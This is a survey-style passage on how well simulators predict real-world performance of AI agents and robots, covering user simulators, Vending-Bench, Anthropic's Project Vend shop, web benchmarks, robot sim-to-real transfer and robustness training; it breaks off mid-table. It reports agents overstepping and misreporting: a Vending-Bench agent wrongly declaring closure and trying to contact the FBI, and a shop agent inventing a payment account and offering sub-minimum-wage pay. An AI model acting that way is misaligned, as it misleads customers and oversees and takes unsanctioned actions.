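On τ-bench, the trained simulator had a calibration error of 6.9 points, compared with 18.8 for GPT-5.5 and 20.8 for Claude Opus 5. Its writing style was slightly less humanlike than GPT-5.5's, so its lower error seems to come from how it behaved rather than how it sounded.

However, the human and simulated results may come from different agents. Phan and colleagues name GPT-5.5 as the agent, but their human success rate of 63.6% is the same as in the March study, where people talked to GPT-5.2. With leading models as customers, the agent succeeded in 82.4% to 84.4% of tasks. If the researchers compared new simulated conversations with the old human ones, a better agent could explain part of the difference. In that case, a simulator that kept GPT-5.5's success rate near 63.6% would be harder to deal with than real customers.

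Developers also use simulated users to train agents, so a simulator's quality can be judged by the agents it produces. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained copies of the same 3-billion-parameter assistant and changed only the simulated user. They then asked 283 people to compare the results:

- People preferred the assistant trained with a role-playing model to the untrained one in 51% of comparisons, which is no detectable improvement.
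- They preferred the assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from human messages in 58% of comparisons with the untrained one, and in 57% of comparisons with the one trained on role-play.

The first assistant's scores had risen during training, when language models judged its conversations with its simulated user, but the improvement did not carry over to conversations with people. On a separate benchmark built from real requests, a larger simulator trained on human messages produced a better assistant, but a larger role-playing simulator did not. The experiment tested a small model in ordinary conversation, so it doesn't show how much a better simulator would help an agent that uses tools.

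Researchers also need a reliable way to tell whether a simulator is good. In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) deliberately damaged a simulator in ten ways and checked whether existing measures of quality gave the damaged versions lower scores. For example, they made the simulator pursue the wrong goal, approve broken work or go easy on one particular agent.

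Measures adapted from each of three earlier studies detected five or six of the ten faults, but those adapted from the March study on τ-bench detected none. The τ-bench measures compare overall patterns such as message length and politeness, so they can miss a customer who asks for the wrong thing in a natural way. None of the four sets of measures detected favouritism towards one agent, although this favouritism changed the agents' ranking. Zhou and colleagues propose measures that detect all ten faults, but designed them with these gaps in mind. By those measures, none of the six simulators they compared was best at all three of ranking agents, reproducing overall behaviour and representing individual users.

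### A simulated vending business

Some simulations replace a whole business. Backlund and Petersson (2025), in *Vending-Bench*, had agents run a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day. It finds suppliers, orders stock by email, fills the machine and sets prices. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, using information about real wholesalers. Customers exist only as a formula:

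daily sales = usual sales × effect of price × effects of weekday, month and weather × effect of variety

GPT-4o sets each product's usual sales, reference price and price sensitivity. The software adds some random variation and limits sales to what is in stock. A simulated customer can respond to a high price only by not buying.

Each model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final net worth of $2,218, while the one person who tried the task finished with $844. But the model's results varied widely, and its worst run ended with $476. In one run, it tried to stock products before they had arrived, concluded that the business had failed and announced its closure. When the daily fee continued, it tried to contact the FBI.

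### A real shop run by Claude

Andon Labs, the company behind *Vending-Bench*, then worked with Anthropic to set up a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran it in early 2025, in the first phase of an experiment called Project Vend. The shop was a small fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. Andon Labs staff restocked it and secretly acted as the wholesaler. The customers were Anthropic employees, who could message the agent on Slack.

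As Anthropic reported, the shop lost money. The table compares some of the agent's problems with what the original simulation contained.

| In the real shop | In the original *Vending-Bench* |
|---|---|
| Customers talked the agent into discounts and free items | Customers cannot negotiate |
| One employee requested a tungsten cube, others followed, and the agent sold cubes below cost | Customers make no special requests |
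| The agent charged $3 for Coke Zero next to a fridge where it was free | The sales formula has no competing seller |
| The agent told customers to send money to an account that it had invented | Customers need no payment instructions |
| The agent said it would make deliveries in person, wearing a blue blazer | Some runs had similar breakdowns |

Most of these failures came from conversations with customers, which the simulation had left out, so its scores did not measure whether an agent would resist a persuasive customer. The simulation did reveal that agents sometimes lose track of their situation during long runs. Some of the shop's mistakes had little to do with how realistic the simulation was. For example, when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a drink that cost $15 online, the agent only promised to keep the request in mind.

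Andon Labs was also running other real shops. The company said in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) that none of its agents had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (December 2025) describes a second phase in which the business improved and weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. Claude Sonnet 4 and later Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the original model. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, track its customers, research prices in a web browser and collect payment before placing an order. Its instructions also required it to check prices and delivery times before making an offer, which Anthropic considers one of the most effective changes.

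A second agent, which acted as chief executive, was less useful. Discounts fell by about 80% after it was added, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. It approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic suggests that this agent shared the shopkeeper's weaknesses because both used the same underlying model.

Customers also kept finding new ways to mislead the agents. Both agents were ready to sign a contract to sell onions at a fixed price in the future, until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. After someone reported shoplifting, the shopkeeper tried to hire that person as a security guard for less than California's minimum wage.

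Project Vend is a case study, so it cannot show which change improved the business. The models, tools, instructions and number of shops all changed during overlapping periods, and there was no unchanged shop for comparison. The employees who were its customers had also begun to tire of asking for discounts, which would have helped even an unchanged agent. The project also doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality. Backlund and Petersson tested none of the models that ran the shop, and the real shop had different products, tools and customers from the simulated one. A paired test would give the same model the same tools and starting stock in several simulated and several real shops.

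Designers can still learn from the real shops what to add to a simulation. According to Epoch AI, the second version of *Vending-Bench* draws on real deployments and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that in an August 2026 contest between three shops, Claude Opus 5 finished a simulated year with the highest average balance, $11,182. The agents could email one another, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price but soon sold below it. The results show that agents can now make money in a harder simulation, but not how they would deal with customers like Anthropic's employees.

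### Copies of websites and live sites

Researchers who test web agents have to choose between control and realism. WebArena, a benchmark from 2023, uses its own versions of common kinds of website, such as a shop and a forum. Testers can reset these sites after each attempt and check exactly what the agent changed. A live site may change its layout, sell out of a product or block automated visitors, and completing a booking on one costs real money.

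*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 300 tasks across 136 live websites, with people judging the results. OpenAI's Operator completed about 61% of the tasks, but several other agents completed only about 30%. Some agents' reported scores on an earlier benchmark, WebVoyager, were near 90%.

Xue and colleagues attribute the difference to WebVoyager's easier tasks and unreliable automatic grading. It is not a gap between sandboxed and live websites, because WebVoyager also uses live sites. An agent's score can therefore be unrealistic even when the agent is tested on live sites. These results come from agents of early 2025, so they are a poor guide to what web agents could do by late 2026.

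To isolate the effect of the sandbox, a researcher would have to give one agent the same tasks on a live site and on a recent copy of it, with the same grader for both. Comparing WebArena scores with scores from a live benchmark doesn't isolate that effect, because the tasks and graders differ as well as the sites.

The simulated customer may also need to use the website. If a shop's agent tells a customer to press a button that isn't there, the customer will notice the mistake only by looking at the page. In *VISTA*, Lu, Shea and colleagues (2026) built a simulated user that can click through a site's real interface and call software functions, which are faster and more reliable than clicking. Some of these functions return invented data and error messages, so testers can repeat an action such as cancelling an exam without affecting anyone's account.

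Lu and colleagues tested a shopping agent and an education company's support agent, and report that this combination revealed a wider range of failures than either method alone. But a language model identified and counted the failures. The count shows how thoroughly the simulator explored each agent's weaknesses, not how often real customers would run into them.

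## Robots trained or tested in simulation and then in the world

A real robot wears out, works no faster than real time and needs someone to reset the scene after each attempt. Developers therefore often train a policy in a simulator and then move it to the robot. More recently, they have also used simulators to test policies trained on real data.

### Where simulators and the physical world differ

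Contact between objects is hard to simulate. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) explains that most simulators treat objects as rigid bodies with simplified surfaces because modelling soft materials and varying friction would take too much computation. Motors also introduce errors, which *Physical AI* (2026) attributes to slack in the gears, limits on force and delays. If the simulator leaves out a delay of 50 milliseconds, an arm moving at half a metre per second will be 2.5 centimetres from where it would be in simulation, which is enough to miss a handle.

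Simulated sensor data and images also differ from real ones. Real depth cameras miss parts of shiny or transparent objects, and simulated images may have the wrong lighting or shadows. The success check can also be wrong, for example if it gives credit for pushing a part to the right depth when the part would fall out of a real fixture. In POMDP terms, errors in contact and motors alter the transitions, errors in the images alter the observations, and a faulty success check alters the rewards. Small errors in any of these can compound during a run.

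*PolaRiS* (Jain, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) separated two of these causes by connecting a real robot to a simulator. Performance did not drop when the policy saw real images and the arm followed the simulator's movements, but it fell by about 25% across three tasks when the policy saw simulated images and the arm moved normally. Appearance was therefore the main problem in this set-up. The study's tasks, such as putting a roll of tape into a container, tolerate small errors in contact, so the result might be different for a task like tightening a screw.

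### The reality gap in evolutionary robotics

The idea of a "reality gap" goes back to evolutionary robotics in the 1990s. Researchers generated many random neural networks, scored how well each one controlled a robot, and repeatedly copied and varied the better ones. This took so many trials that simulation was the obvious choice. But the roboticist Rodney Brooks warned in 1992 that programs which worked well on simulated robots would almost certainly fail on real ones.

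In *Noise and The Reality Gap* (1995), Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey tested how the level of noise in a simulator affected the match between a robot's simulated and real behaviour. They used the Khepera, a wheeled robot 5.8 centimetres across, and built the simulator from measurements of its sensors and motors. In the simulator they evolved controllers for avoiding obstacles and for driving towards a lamp. They set the simulated noise to zero, to the real robot's level, or to twice that level, and did five evolutionary runs for each combination of task and noise level. They then loaded the controllers into the real robot and scored, out of 10, how closely its behaviour matched the simulation.

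| Noise in the simulator | Obstacle avoidance | Light seeking |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Same as the real robot | 8.0 | 7.8 |
| Double | 6.8 | 5.4 |

In simulation, one controller that evolved without noise turned exactly 90 degrees at each wall and circled the arena indefinitely. The real robot's turns were never exact, so it drifted off this route and hit objects on the side where the controller ignored its sensors. Another controller, which evolved with double noise, needed random fluctuations to move forwards when it faced the lamp, because the signals from its two light sensors were slightly too weak to drive the wheels. The fluctuations on the real robot were too small, so it mostly jittered from side to side.

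The scores are subjective and each average covers only five controllers, but the two failures show how a search for high scores will exploit any regular feature of the simulator, including its noise. In 1997 Jakobi proposed simulating only the features that a task needs and varying everything else at random, so that controllers couldn't rely on it.

### Domain randomisation

Domain randomisation applies a similar idea to modern reinforcement learning. Instead of trying to find the one correct simulator, the developer trains a single policy in many different ones:

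1. Choose the uncertain parameters, such as friction, mass, motor delay and lighting, and a range for each.
2. At the start of each episode, draw a value for every parameter and keep it fixed until the episode ends.
3. Let the policy act without telling it the values.
4. Update the policy to increase its average reward over many such episodes.

If ξ stands for one set of parameter values and p for the distribution they come from, training maximises

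J(π) = average of J(π, ξ) over values ξ drawn from p

where J(π, ξ) is the total reward that policy π can expect in a simulator with parameters ξ. The policy does not need to know the real robot's friction in advance. A policy with memory can also work out the hidden values as it goes, for example by noticing that an object has started to slip.

If the range of simulated conditions is too narrow, it may not include the real ones, but too wide a range can make the policy overcautious. For example, when a robot carries a cup on a tray, the cup slides if the acceleration exceeds μg, where μ is the coefficient of friction between cup and tray and g is 9.8 m/s². If the real μ is 0.5, the robot could safely accelerate at 4.9 m/s² and cover one metre in 0.9 seconds, speeding up for the first half and braking for the second. A policy that never spills for any μ between 0.4 and 0.6 needs 1.0 second.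 If the range is 0.1 to 0.9, it needs 2.0 seconds, more than twice as long as necessary. A policy that maximises average reward might instead move faster and accept spills when friction is low, depending on the penalty for spilling.

*Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World* (2017) describes an early demonstration in which Tobin and colleagues trained a network to locate objects using only simulated images with random textures, lighting and camera positions. The images were unrealistic, but the network located real objects to within about 1.5 centimetres. A robot using it picked up the target in 38 of 40 attempts. The network only located the object, and conventional software planned the arm's movements.

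OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (2019) addressed a much harder contact problem, turning a cube's faces with one hand. A conventional algorithm chose the moves, and a policy trained in simulation carried them out. The training system automatically widened the range of each simulation parameter when the policy was doing well, so training did not begin with the full range. Transfer to the real hand was possible but unreliable: the hand completed the hardest scrambles in 20% of attempts and sequences about half as long in 60%.

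### Swift and its corrected simulator

Another approach is to measure how the simulator is wrong and correct it. Kaufmann and colleagues did this for Swift, an autonomous racing drone, in *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (2023). They first trained a policy in simulation and flew it on the real drone, while a motion-capture system recorded the drone's true position. The recordings showed two kinds of error:

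- **Perception.** The drone estimated its position from a camera and motion sensors, and these estimates drifted from the true position. The researchers fitted a statistical model to the errors, which could then generate new errors of the same kind.
- **Motion.** The real drone did not accelerate exactly as the simulator predicted. A second model estimated the missing force from similar moments in the recorded flights.

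They added both models to the simulator and continued training there. Swift then raced three human champions on a track with seven gates, winning 15 of 25 races and setting the fastest time of the event. It collided with its opponent in 4 of its 10 losses, collided with a gate in another 4, and flew slower than its opponent in the other 2.

The drone's simulator only had to be accurate for one track. A racing drone touches nothing if all goes well, so the simulator did not need to model contact in detail. The researchers also knew the course beforehand and could measure flights on it. Swift had not learned to recover from a crash, whereas human pilots often carry on if their drone still works.

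### Ranking policies and predicting their success rates

A general robot policy takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the carrot on the plate", and outputs movements. Testing one properly requires many runs with many objects, so replacing some of those runs with simulation would save a lot of work. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, built a set of simulated tests called SIMPLER. They pasted photographs of the real room behind the simulated robot, copied the colours of real objects, and tuned the simulated arm until it followed recorded movements closely.

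They then ran the same policies in SIMPLER and on real robots. If Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i and Sᵢ its simulated one, the correlation is

r = Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)(Sᵢ − S̄) / √[Σ(Rᵢ − R̄)² × Σ(Sᵢ − S̄)²]

where R̄ and S̄ are the averages. It equals 1 when the points lie exactly on a rising straight line, even if that line is far from Rᵢ = Sᵢ. The second measure, mean maximum rank violation, counts ranking errors by how much they matter:

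1. For each policy, find all the others that the simulator wrongly places above or below it.
2. Take the largest difference in real success rate between the policy and any of these, or 0 if there are none.
3. Average the results over all policies.

Swapping two policies that are almost equally good therefore costs little. Three invented policies show why neither measure is about predicting success rates:

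| | Real robot | Simulator X | Simulator Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 50% | 70% |
| Policy B | 60% | 35% | 72% |
| Policy C | 40% | 20% | 38% |
| Correlation with reality | | 1.00 | 0.84 |
| Ranking error | | 0 points | 13.3 points |
| Average error in success rate | | 25 points | 8 points |

Simulator X is perfect by both measures, although it understates every success rate by at least 20 points. It is the better tool for choosing a policy. Simulator Y gives more accurate success rates on average but would lead a developer to choose B, which fails twice as often as A. To decide whether A is good enough for a factory, the developer would need real tests, at least enough to correct X's scores.

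The results for picking up a cola can have the same character. Each policy had 75 real runs.

| Policy | Real | SIMPLER |
|---|---|---|
| RT-1, partly trained | 92.0% | 71.0% |
| RT-2-X | 90.7% | 78.7% |
| RT-1, fully trained | 85.3% | 85.7% |
| RT-1-X | 76.0% | 56.7% |
| Octo-Base | 29.3% | 17.0% |
| RT-1, barely trained | 13.3% | 2.7% |

SIMPLER ranked the best three policies in exactly the reverse order, even though the correlation between simulated and real success rates is 0.98 and the ranking error is only 3.1 points. The ranking error is small because the three policies' real success rates are close, too close for 75 runs to settle the true order. The high correlation comes largely from the two weak policies. Among the four policies that succeeded in more than 75% of real runs, it is only 0.62. Developers checking whether the latest version beats last week's are usually comparing policies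 as close as these.

Further tests suggest that rankings stay reliable despite some errors in the simulated physics. Li and colleagues varied the can's mass between 10 and 80 grams and the gripper's friction by a factor of eight. Success rates changed by up to 15%, but the correlation with real-world results never fell below 0.95. These effects are far smaller than the worst case the simulation lemma allows.

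SIMPLER also predicted a weakness before the researchers had seen it on a real robot. In simulation, Octo-Base's success rate on the can task ranged from 0% to 29.3% depending on the colouring of the robot's arm, while RT-1-X was less sensitive. When the researchers wrapped the real arm in gift paper, Octo-Base's success rate fell from 29.3% to 0% and RT-1-X's from 76% to 52%.

### Paired evaluations in 2025 and 2026

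Newer studies often use a large set of real tests as the standard for comparison. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), evaluators at seven universities compared seven general policies on the same type of robot arm. Each evaluator arranged a scene, wrote an instruction, and ran two policies without knowing which they were. After each of the 612 comparisons, they also ran the other five policies on the same task, for a total of 4,284 runs.

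RoboArena's comparisons reproduced the ranking from all 4,284 runs better than a conventional real-robot test did with 17 fixed tasks and 44 runs per policy. This result favours RoboArena somewhat, because the full ranking comes from the same tasks as its comparisons. Still, a test on real robots can also mislead if it covers only a few settings.

RoboArena involves no simulation, but researchers have since tried to match its results in several simulators. Jain and colleagues turn a two- to five-minute video of a real scene into a simulated copy that a policy can view from any angle. They built six such copies and ran each policy 20 times in each real scene and 50 times in its copy. The correlation between real and simulated results averaged 0.9, and the lowest for any scene was 0.81. LIBERO, a popular benchmark with hand-built scenes, was much less informative because nearly all the policies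 scored between 90% and 95% on it, even though some did well and others badly on the real robot.

*WorldComposer* (2026) also builds its scenes from real ones, and *RoboLab* (2026) provides 120 simulated tasks. *RoboWorld* (2026) instead uses a neural network that generates video of the predicted results of the robot's actions. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) compared three existing simulators, SIMPLER, VLA-Arena and REALM, on nine tasks, using 11,800 simulated and 1,115 real runs.

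| Simulator and study | Policies | Real results used | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIMPLER, Li and colleagues | 6 | Three kinds of task | 0.92 |
| PolaRiS, Jain and colleagues | 4, one in two versions | 20 runs per policy in each of six scenes | 0.90 |
| The same | The same | RoboArena scores | 0.98 |
| *WorldComposer* | 4 | Three tasks | 0.91 |
| *RoboLab* | 4 | RoboArena ratings | 0.68 |
| REALM, June 2026 comparison | 5 | 5 runs per policy, task and type of change | 0.79 |
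| VLA-Arena, same comparison | 5 | The same | 0.73 |
| SIMPLER, same comparison | 5 | The same | 0.40 |
| *RoboWorld* | 8 | RoboArena leaderboard | 0.99 |

These correlations are less certain than they look, because most rest on only four or five policies. RoboLab ranked its four policies in the same order as the real-world tests, but a random ranking would do so one time in 24. If simulated and real scores were unrelated, four policies would still give a correlation of 0.68 or more about one time in six. Repeating the runs makes each policy's score more precise but doesn't remove the uncertainty that comes from testing so few policies.

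A single unusual policy can also account for most of a correlation. *AnyRank* (October 2026) checked how well a video-generating simulator predicted RoboArena results for seven policies. The correlation was high when a policy called PG-Bin was included, but the simulator was little help in ranking the other six. *AnyRank* concludes that existing simulators are weak predictors when the starting conditions are many and varied. Jain and colleagues had similar trouble with an earlier video model, which often generated false outcomes when the robot touched an object. RoboWorld's result with eight policies is more encouraging, and its correlation improved as the number and variety of tests increased.

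SIMPLER's decline from 0.92 to 0.40 shows the risk of relying on an old validation. The newer comparison used other policies, tasks and robots, so it can't establish what caused the decline. One likely factor is that many recent policies use a camera on the robot's wrist, while SIMPLER's pasted backgrounds work only for a fixed camera. Noise in the real-world tests may also have lowered all three simulators' results, since each real success rate comes from about 45 runs and could easily be off by 10 points. But *AutoEval* (2025) had already found that SIMPLER matched human-run tests less closely than an automated system using real robots did.

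Many simulators now require a policy to have some extra training before they can test it. Jain and colleagues mix about 350 simulated demonstrations, recorded in other scenes, into each policy's usual data. Without this step, the correlation was too low to rank the policies. In the June comparison, a little training in REALM raised its correlation from 0.79 to 0.88. Too much training lowers it, because the policies begin to fit the simulator itself. The rankings in *MESA* (November 2026) broadly match RoboArena's, but only after each type of policy has trained on MESA's own data. Policies trained on real data scored too low in the simulator to be ranked. MESA therefore compares policy designs more than the finished policies that someone would put on a robot.

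The direction of the error in success rates also varies. Five of the six policies in the can task scored lower in SIMPLER than in reality, while *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (2026) reports slightly higher scores in simulation. A developer therefore can't correct simulated results by reducing them by a standard amount.

### New objects and new homes

Unfamiliar objects remain a weak point for general robot policies. In the June 2026 comparison, researchers changed the lighting and image quality, the wording of the instruction, the layout of the scene, or the object to handle, one at a time. For each policy, they scored the least damaging change 0 and the most damaging 1, with the others in between.

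| Change | Real robot | REALM | VLA-Arena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lighting and image quality | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Wording | 0.24 | 0.47 | 0.03 |
| Layout | 0.68 | 0.64 | 1.00 |
| Unseen object | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.30 |

Unseen objects averaged 1.00 on the real robot, which means they did the most damage to all five policies, including π0.5 and GR00T N1.7. The scale does not measure how many points each change lowered the scores by. A developer who relied on VLA-Arena would work on layout first, although unseen objects are the bigger problem on the real robot.

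Most of these tests used a single robot arm at a table. I think the clearest controlled result for homes is an older one from April 2025, when the company Physical Intelligence tested π0.5 on a wheeled robot that tidied kitchens and bedrooms it had not seen in training.

The policy performed better as the number of training locations increased. With data from about 100 locations, it did roughly as well in new rooms as a version trained on data from those rooms. More varied training data can therefore close much of the gap between familiar and unfamiliar homes, as extra levels did for the game-playing agents in CoinRun. The tasks were simple, such as putting dishes in a sink, and the robot still made mistakes in both familiar and unfamiliar rooms.

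### Lessons for software agents

Paired tests already exist for simulated customers, and Jain and colleagues' method of replacing one simulated part at a time would suit software too. A simulated shop may correctly show which of two agents is better, but an agent's 80% success rate there doesn't show that real customers would get what they want 80% of the time. As with SIMPLER, a simulated customer that matched real people's results for last year's agents needs checking again with this year's.

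Developers used recordings of real flights to correct specific errors in Swift's simulator, and others have trained simulated users on human conversations for the same purpose. Developers have also borrowed domain randomisation to vary the tools that language agents train with.

The comparison has limits because customers respond to what an agent does, as those in Project Vend did, while friction does not respond to a robot. A roboticist can measure friction on a few surfaces and choose a range that probably covers the rest, but no similar range exists for the requests that people might invent. A simulator built from past conversations can miss tricks that customers discover later.

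In other respects, software is easier to simulate than a robot's surroundings. A coding benchmark runs the project's actual code, so it has no equivalent of the badly modelled friction in a robot simulator. It differs from real work mainly in the requests, the colleagues and the grading.

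## Training methods meant to make language agents more robust

To make language agents more robust, researchers have borrowed domain randomisation from robotics, adding noise to training environments. They have also chosen the environments more carefully or generated thousands of them. A higher score after such training may mean that the agent has become more competent in general, or only that it has practised under a few more conditions.

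To tell these apart, researchers need to test the agent under conditions that training left out. They should also compare the agent with the model before training, because ordinary training can make a model worse outside its training environment, and a method that only limits this damage can look like an improvement.

### What training in one environment costs elsewhere

In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, in one of four environments and tested it in the other three. The environments were WebShop, ALFWorld, Sokoban and SciWorld, a simulated laboratory where the agent might have to test whether an unknown substance conducts electricity.

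The original model almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld, so it had almost no skill there to lose. The researchers therefore first used supervised training to teach the model to copy recorded runs, mostly expert demonstrations from SciWorld. The table shows success rates before and after the reinforcement learning that followed, with each agent's score in its own training environment in bold.

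| Trained in | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 21.9% | 38.3% | 14.1% | 18.0% |
| ALFWorld | **82.5%** | 30.5% | 9.8% | 10.0% |
| WebShop | 17.0% | **67.0%** | 9.0% | 13.8% |
| Sokoban | 20.0% | 34.0% | **49.8%** | 13.0% |
| SciWorld | 19.8% | 35.8% | 12.0% | **38.2%** |

All 12 scores outside the training environment fell. Xi and colleagues found small average gains in a similar experiment, so such losses are not inevitable, but they used different models and starting points.

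Liu and colleagues measured two properties of each environment to explain why some did less damage than others. They ran the starting model 128 times in each environment, for up to 50 steps per run. They defined the richness of state information as the average number of characters in the text describing the state, and planning complexity as the average number of steps per run, counting a failed run as 50.

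| Environment | Characters per state | Planning complexity | Average loss in the other three |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 2.2 points |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 3.7 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 4.7 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 6.7 |

The two environments that did the least damage have long descriptions and require a lot of planning. WebShop has long product pages but needs little planning, and ALFWorld's descriptions are short. Liu and colleagues suggest that an agent that must pick out relevant facts and plan several moves ahead learns habits that are useful elsewhere.

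They explain a surprising result on the science tasks the same way. ALFWorld resembles SciWorld, since both have rooms and objects to handle, while Sokoban is an abstract grid. Yet training on ALFWorld lowered the model's SciWorld score from 18.0% to 10.0%, while training on Sokoban lowered it only to 13.0%.

### How far four environments can support the explanation

Four environments are very few for a correlation. Neither property alone puts them in the right order, and the researchers chose the two properties after seeing the results. The model also had a slightly higher science score after training on WebShop, which has the lowest planning complexity, than after training on Sokoban.

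The agent trained in ALFWorld had also improved much more in its own environment than the Sokoban agent had, which could explain why it forgot more. To test this, Liu and colleagues trained the Sokoban agent for twice as long, until it had improved more in Sokoban than the other agent had in ALFWorld. The Sokoban agent still scored higher in WebShop (36.9% against 30.5%), but its science score fell to 9.7%, just below the ALFWorld agent's 10.0%. Its earlier advantage on science tasks may therefore have come from stopping training sooner.

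The measures are also rough. Sokoban's descriptions are long partly because the researchers listed the coordinates of every wall. Drawing the same six-by-six board with one symbol per square would take only 36 characters, but the model learned little from that format. The planning measure mostly reflects how often one model failed. If the model succeeded about as often in these runs as in the main tests, its successful runs took about 7 steps in Sokoban and 13 in ALFWorld.

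*EnterpriseBench Corecraft* (2026) attributes the transfer it observed after training in a simulated workplace to realistic tasks, varied difficulty and expert-written grading criteria. Because the environment had all three properties, the result does not show that realism was responsible. It is compatible with Liu and colleagues' finding that realism alone did not protect the agent trained in ALFWorld.

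### Irrelevant detail in the observations

Liu and colleagues then made the training environments richer by adding text irrelevant to the task. In ALFWorld, the agent might read about a rusty spoon near the sink. They added advertisements and unsuitable products to WebShop, and unreachable objects such as broken crates to Sokoban. The goals, actions and rewards stayed the same. Only about half of the training runs included the extra text, because too much of it made the tasks hard to learn.

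The researchers did this for three training environments and two starting models: the one described above and one that had received only brief reinforcement learning in WebShop. Of the 15 scores in other environments, 11 rose, 3 fell and 1 stayed the same. These scores rose by 2.8 points on average, and performance in the training environment changed by no more than 4 points.

Mostly, though, the extra text only reduced the losses. Just one of the 15 scores exceeded the starting model's, when an agent trained in WebShop reached about 25.9% in ALFWorld, up from 21.9%.

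This is the study's only direct intervention on richness, and the researchers did not vary planning complexity. The added text made the observations both longer and more varied. The agent may have benefited from practice at ignoring distractions rather than from richer states. Adding the same irrelevant sentences to every observation would help distinguish these explanations, because it would lengthen the text without making it more varied.

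### What reasoning and supervised training preserved

The agents normally wrote out their reasoning before each action. When Liu and colleagues turned this off during both training and testing, scores in environments the agents had not trained in fell in 13 of the 17 comparisons they report. The agent trained in ALFWorld had the largest drop, from 30.5% to 1.0% in WebShop. Reasoning did not always help in the training environment. Without it, one agent's score in ALFWorld rose from 73% to 77%, and another agent gained 60.7 points in Sokoban, compared with 35.7 with reasoning.

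The drop may occur because an agent that acts without reasoning learns shortcuts that work only in its training environment. But the study does not report how well the models did without reasoning before training, so training may not have caused all of the drop.

Supervised training protected some skills but weakened others. The model that had received only brief reinforcement learning in WebShop fell from 34.4% to 15.0% there after training in Sokoban. The model that received supervised training first fell only from 38.3% to 34.0%. The supervised data included WebShop runs by an earlier version of the model, and the researchers had kept the failed runs. Familiarity with an environment may therefore be enough to make skills there last, even without expert examples.

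Sokoban was not in the supervised data. After WebShop training, the Sokoban score of the model without supervised training hardly changed, from 12.5% to 12.8%, while the score of the model with supervised training fell from 14.1% to 9.0%. Supervised training thus seems to have changed what the model retained, though Sokoban is the only environment outside the supervised data that could test this.

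### Training on perturbed tool data

In the study that introduced AgentRobustBench, Zhou and colleagues tested a training method called ToolRL-DR. They took an existing reinforcement learning recipe for teaching Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct to call tools and replaced its roughly 4,000 clean examples with perturbed ones containing typos, paraphrases, duplicate tools, and misleading names or descriptions. They left out runtime errors such as timeouts to test whether the training would transfer to them.

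The loss from runtime errors was 31.5 points after training on clean data and 23.1 points after training on perturbed data, a reduction of about 27%. Accuracy without perturbations was 63.8% and 64.3%, a difference well within the margin of error. The comparison looks different with the original model included:

| Training of the 3B model | Accuracy, no errors | Accuracy, runtime errors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
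| No training on tools | 60.8% | 37.1% | 23.7 points |
| Supervised, clean data | 59.8% | 2.1% | 57.7 |
| Reinforcement learning, clean data | 63.8% | 32.3% | 31.5 |
| Reinforcement learning, perturbed data | 64.3% | 41.2% | 23.1 |

Training on clean data made the model more vulnerable to runtime errors, but training on perturbed data did not. The agent trained on perturbed data was about 4 points more accurate than the original model, both with and without runtime errors, but the margin of error was about 7 points, so this does not establish an improvement. The supervised model could hardly recover from errors, perhaps because its training examples never included a failed call.

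The agent trained on perturbed data was more persistent. Failures after runtime errors fell from 808 to 702. Cases where the agent made no second call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462. AgentRobustBench rewards persistence even after an error message about invalid credentials, so these results do not show whether the agent learned when a retry makes sense.

Zhou and colleagues also trained an agent on data with other perturbations but no misleading tool names or descriptions, then tested it on misleading ones. Its accuracy was 23.0%, compared with 18.8% after training on clean data. When a training set of the same size included misleading names and descriptions, accuracy reached 30.3%. Roughly a third of the improvement was therefore possible without training on this kind of perturbation, and the rest required it.

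### Noise during longer tasks

Zhou and colleagues used short tasks with fixed inputs. In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) instead trained Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on conversations in which the agent uses tools to serve a simulated customer. They added much the same kinds of user and tool noise as AgentNoiseBench. User noise changes the simulated customer's behaviour before the task begins, and tool noise changes some tool results during the task.

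The agent attempts each task many times, at first without noise. The training software then compares its success rates:

Δ = success rate without noise − success rate with noise

When Δ falls below 5 points, the software makes the noise more severe and adds it to a larger share of the attempts, up to half.

The learning algorithm scores each attempt against others at the same task by calculating (r − μ)/σ, where r is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Chen and colleagues put clean and noisy attempts in separate groups. If 80% of clean attempts and 40% of noisy ones succeeded, every success would score 0.82 in a combined group with equal numbers of each. In separate groups, a clean success would score 0.50 and a noisy one 1.22, so the agent would learn more from succeeding in noisy conditions.

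The table gives average success rates across six kinds of customer service, including retail, airlines and food delivery. "Ordinary" means the same learning algorithm without noise.

| Model and training | Tests without noise | Tests with noise |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 19.3% | 14.9% |
| Ordinary | 28.6% | 22.1% |
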